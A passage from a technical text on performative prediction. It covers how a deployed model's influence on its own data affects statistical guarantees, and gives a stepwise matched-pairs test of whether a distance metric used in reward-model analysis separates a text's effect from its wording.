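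Gao and colleagues also point out that their estimates are local. Their intervals for the stable model still rely on a separate bound that holds for all models. Zhang, Hou and Zhang (2026), in *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction*, extend this kind of inference to several organisations whose models affect each other's data, with a single organisation as a special case.

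Underestimating the sensitivity can lead someone to collect far too little data. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) studies prediction sets, which list several possible outcomes and should contain the right one with a chosen probability. It assumes that the sensitivity L, measured in total variation, is known. The data needed for sets that remain valid at the stable model grow in proportion to 1/(1 − L)², so they are 4 times the usual amount at L = 0.5 and 100 times at L = 0.9. Someone who believes L is 0.5 when it is 0.9 would therefore collect only 1/25 of the data needed. When L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee valid and informative sets for every system with that sensitivity.

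One of their examples suggests a way to estimate L without deploying a series of models. A bank lends to everyone above a cutoff score, and a loan changes an applicant's probability of default by λ. If the density of applicants' scores is at most B, then L is at most λB. The bank could estimate λ and B from ordinary records and a small trial. With λ = 0.1 and B = 3, L would be at most 0.3.

### Checking a metric on matched pairs

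Before measuring ε with a new metric, a developer can test whether the metric separates effect from wording. This test follows the design of Frias's 2×2 audit, using outputs from the developer's own policy.

1. Collect originals from policies trained before and after a refit, including any known exploits.
2. Write four variants of each. Two stay close to the original wording and two are complete rewrites. In each pair, one variant keeps the effect of the original and the other changes it.
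3. Have two people check the effects independently, by running the code or looking up the facts. They should not be the judges who label the training data.
4. Spread the changes over the beginning, middle and end of the texts. Kornhardt and colleagues found that a popular score based on a model's last internal vector missed random words inserted near the beginning.
5. Fix every setting of the metric, then compute the distance from each original to its variants.
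6. Divide the largest distance to a rewrite with the same effect by the smallest distance to a near copy with a different effect.

The table applies this to the 200-word warning about the bridge. The near copies replace "unsafe" with "dangerous" or with "safe". The embedding distances are again illustrative.

| Metric | Near copy, same effect | Near copy, different effect | Rewrite, same effect | Rewrite, different effect | Ratio in step 6 |
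|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 120 |
| Embedding | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Behavioural | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Edit distance fails because it doesn't distinguish between the two near copies or between the two rewrites. The ratio of 120 matches the ρ calculated earlier, where probability moved to the paraphrase at a rate of 1 per unit of θ and the labels differed by 1. For other systems, the developer should multiply the ratio by the actual rate and gradient difference, then divide by γ. If the result is 1 or more, the metric is unlikely to give a useful guarantee.

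Averages are not enough, since a single bad pair can determine β. If 300 sets of variants contain no failure, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent for similar texts. However, training doesn't select texts at random and may lead the policy to the remaining failures, so the test is worth repeating with new outputs after each refit.

If the metric passes, the developer can use it to measure ε and β, then calculate ρ. Finally, the developer refits both reward models on their own policies' data and divides the distance between the refits by ‖θ − θ′‖. By the theorem, this quotient can't exceed the true ρ, so if the calculated ρ is lower than the quotient by more than sampling error, it must be wrong. In the bridge example, combining an edit-distance ε with a behavioural β gave a ρ of 0.02. The refits would be four times as far apart as the original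 models, giving a quotient of 4 and showing that 0.02 is too low.
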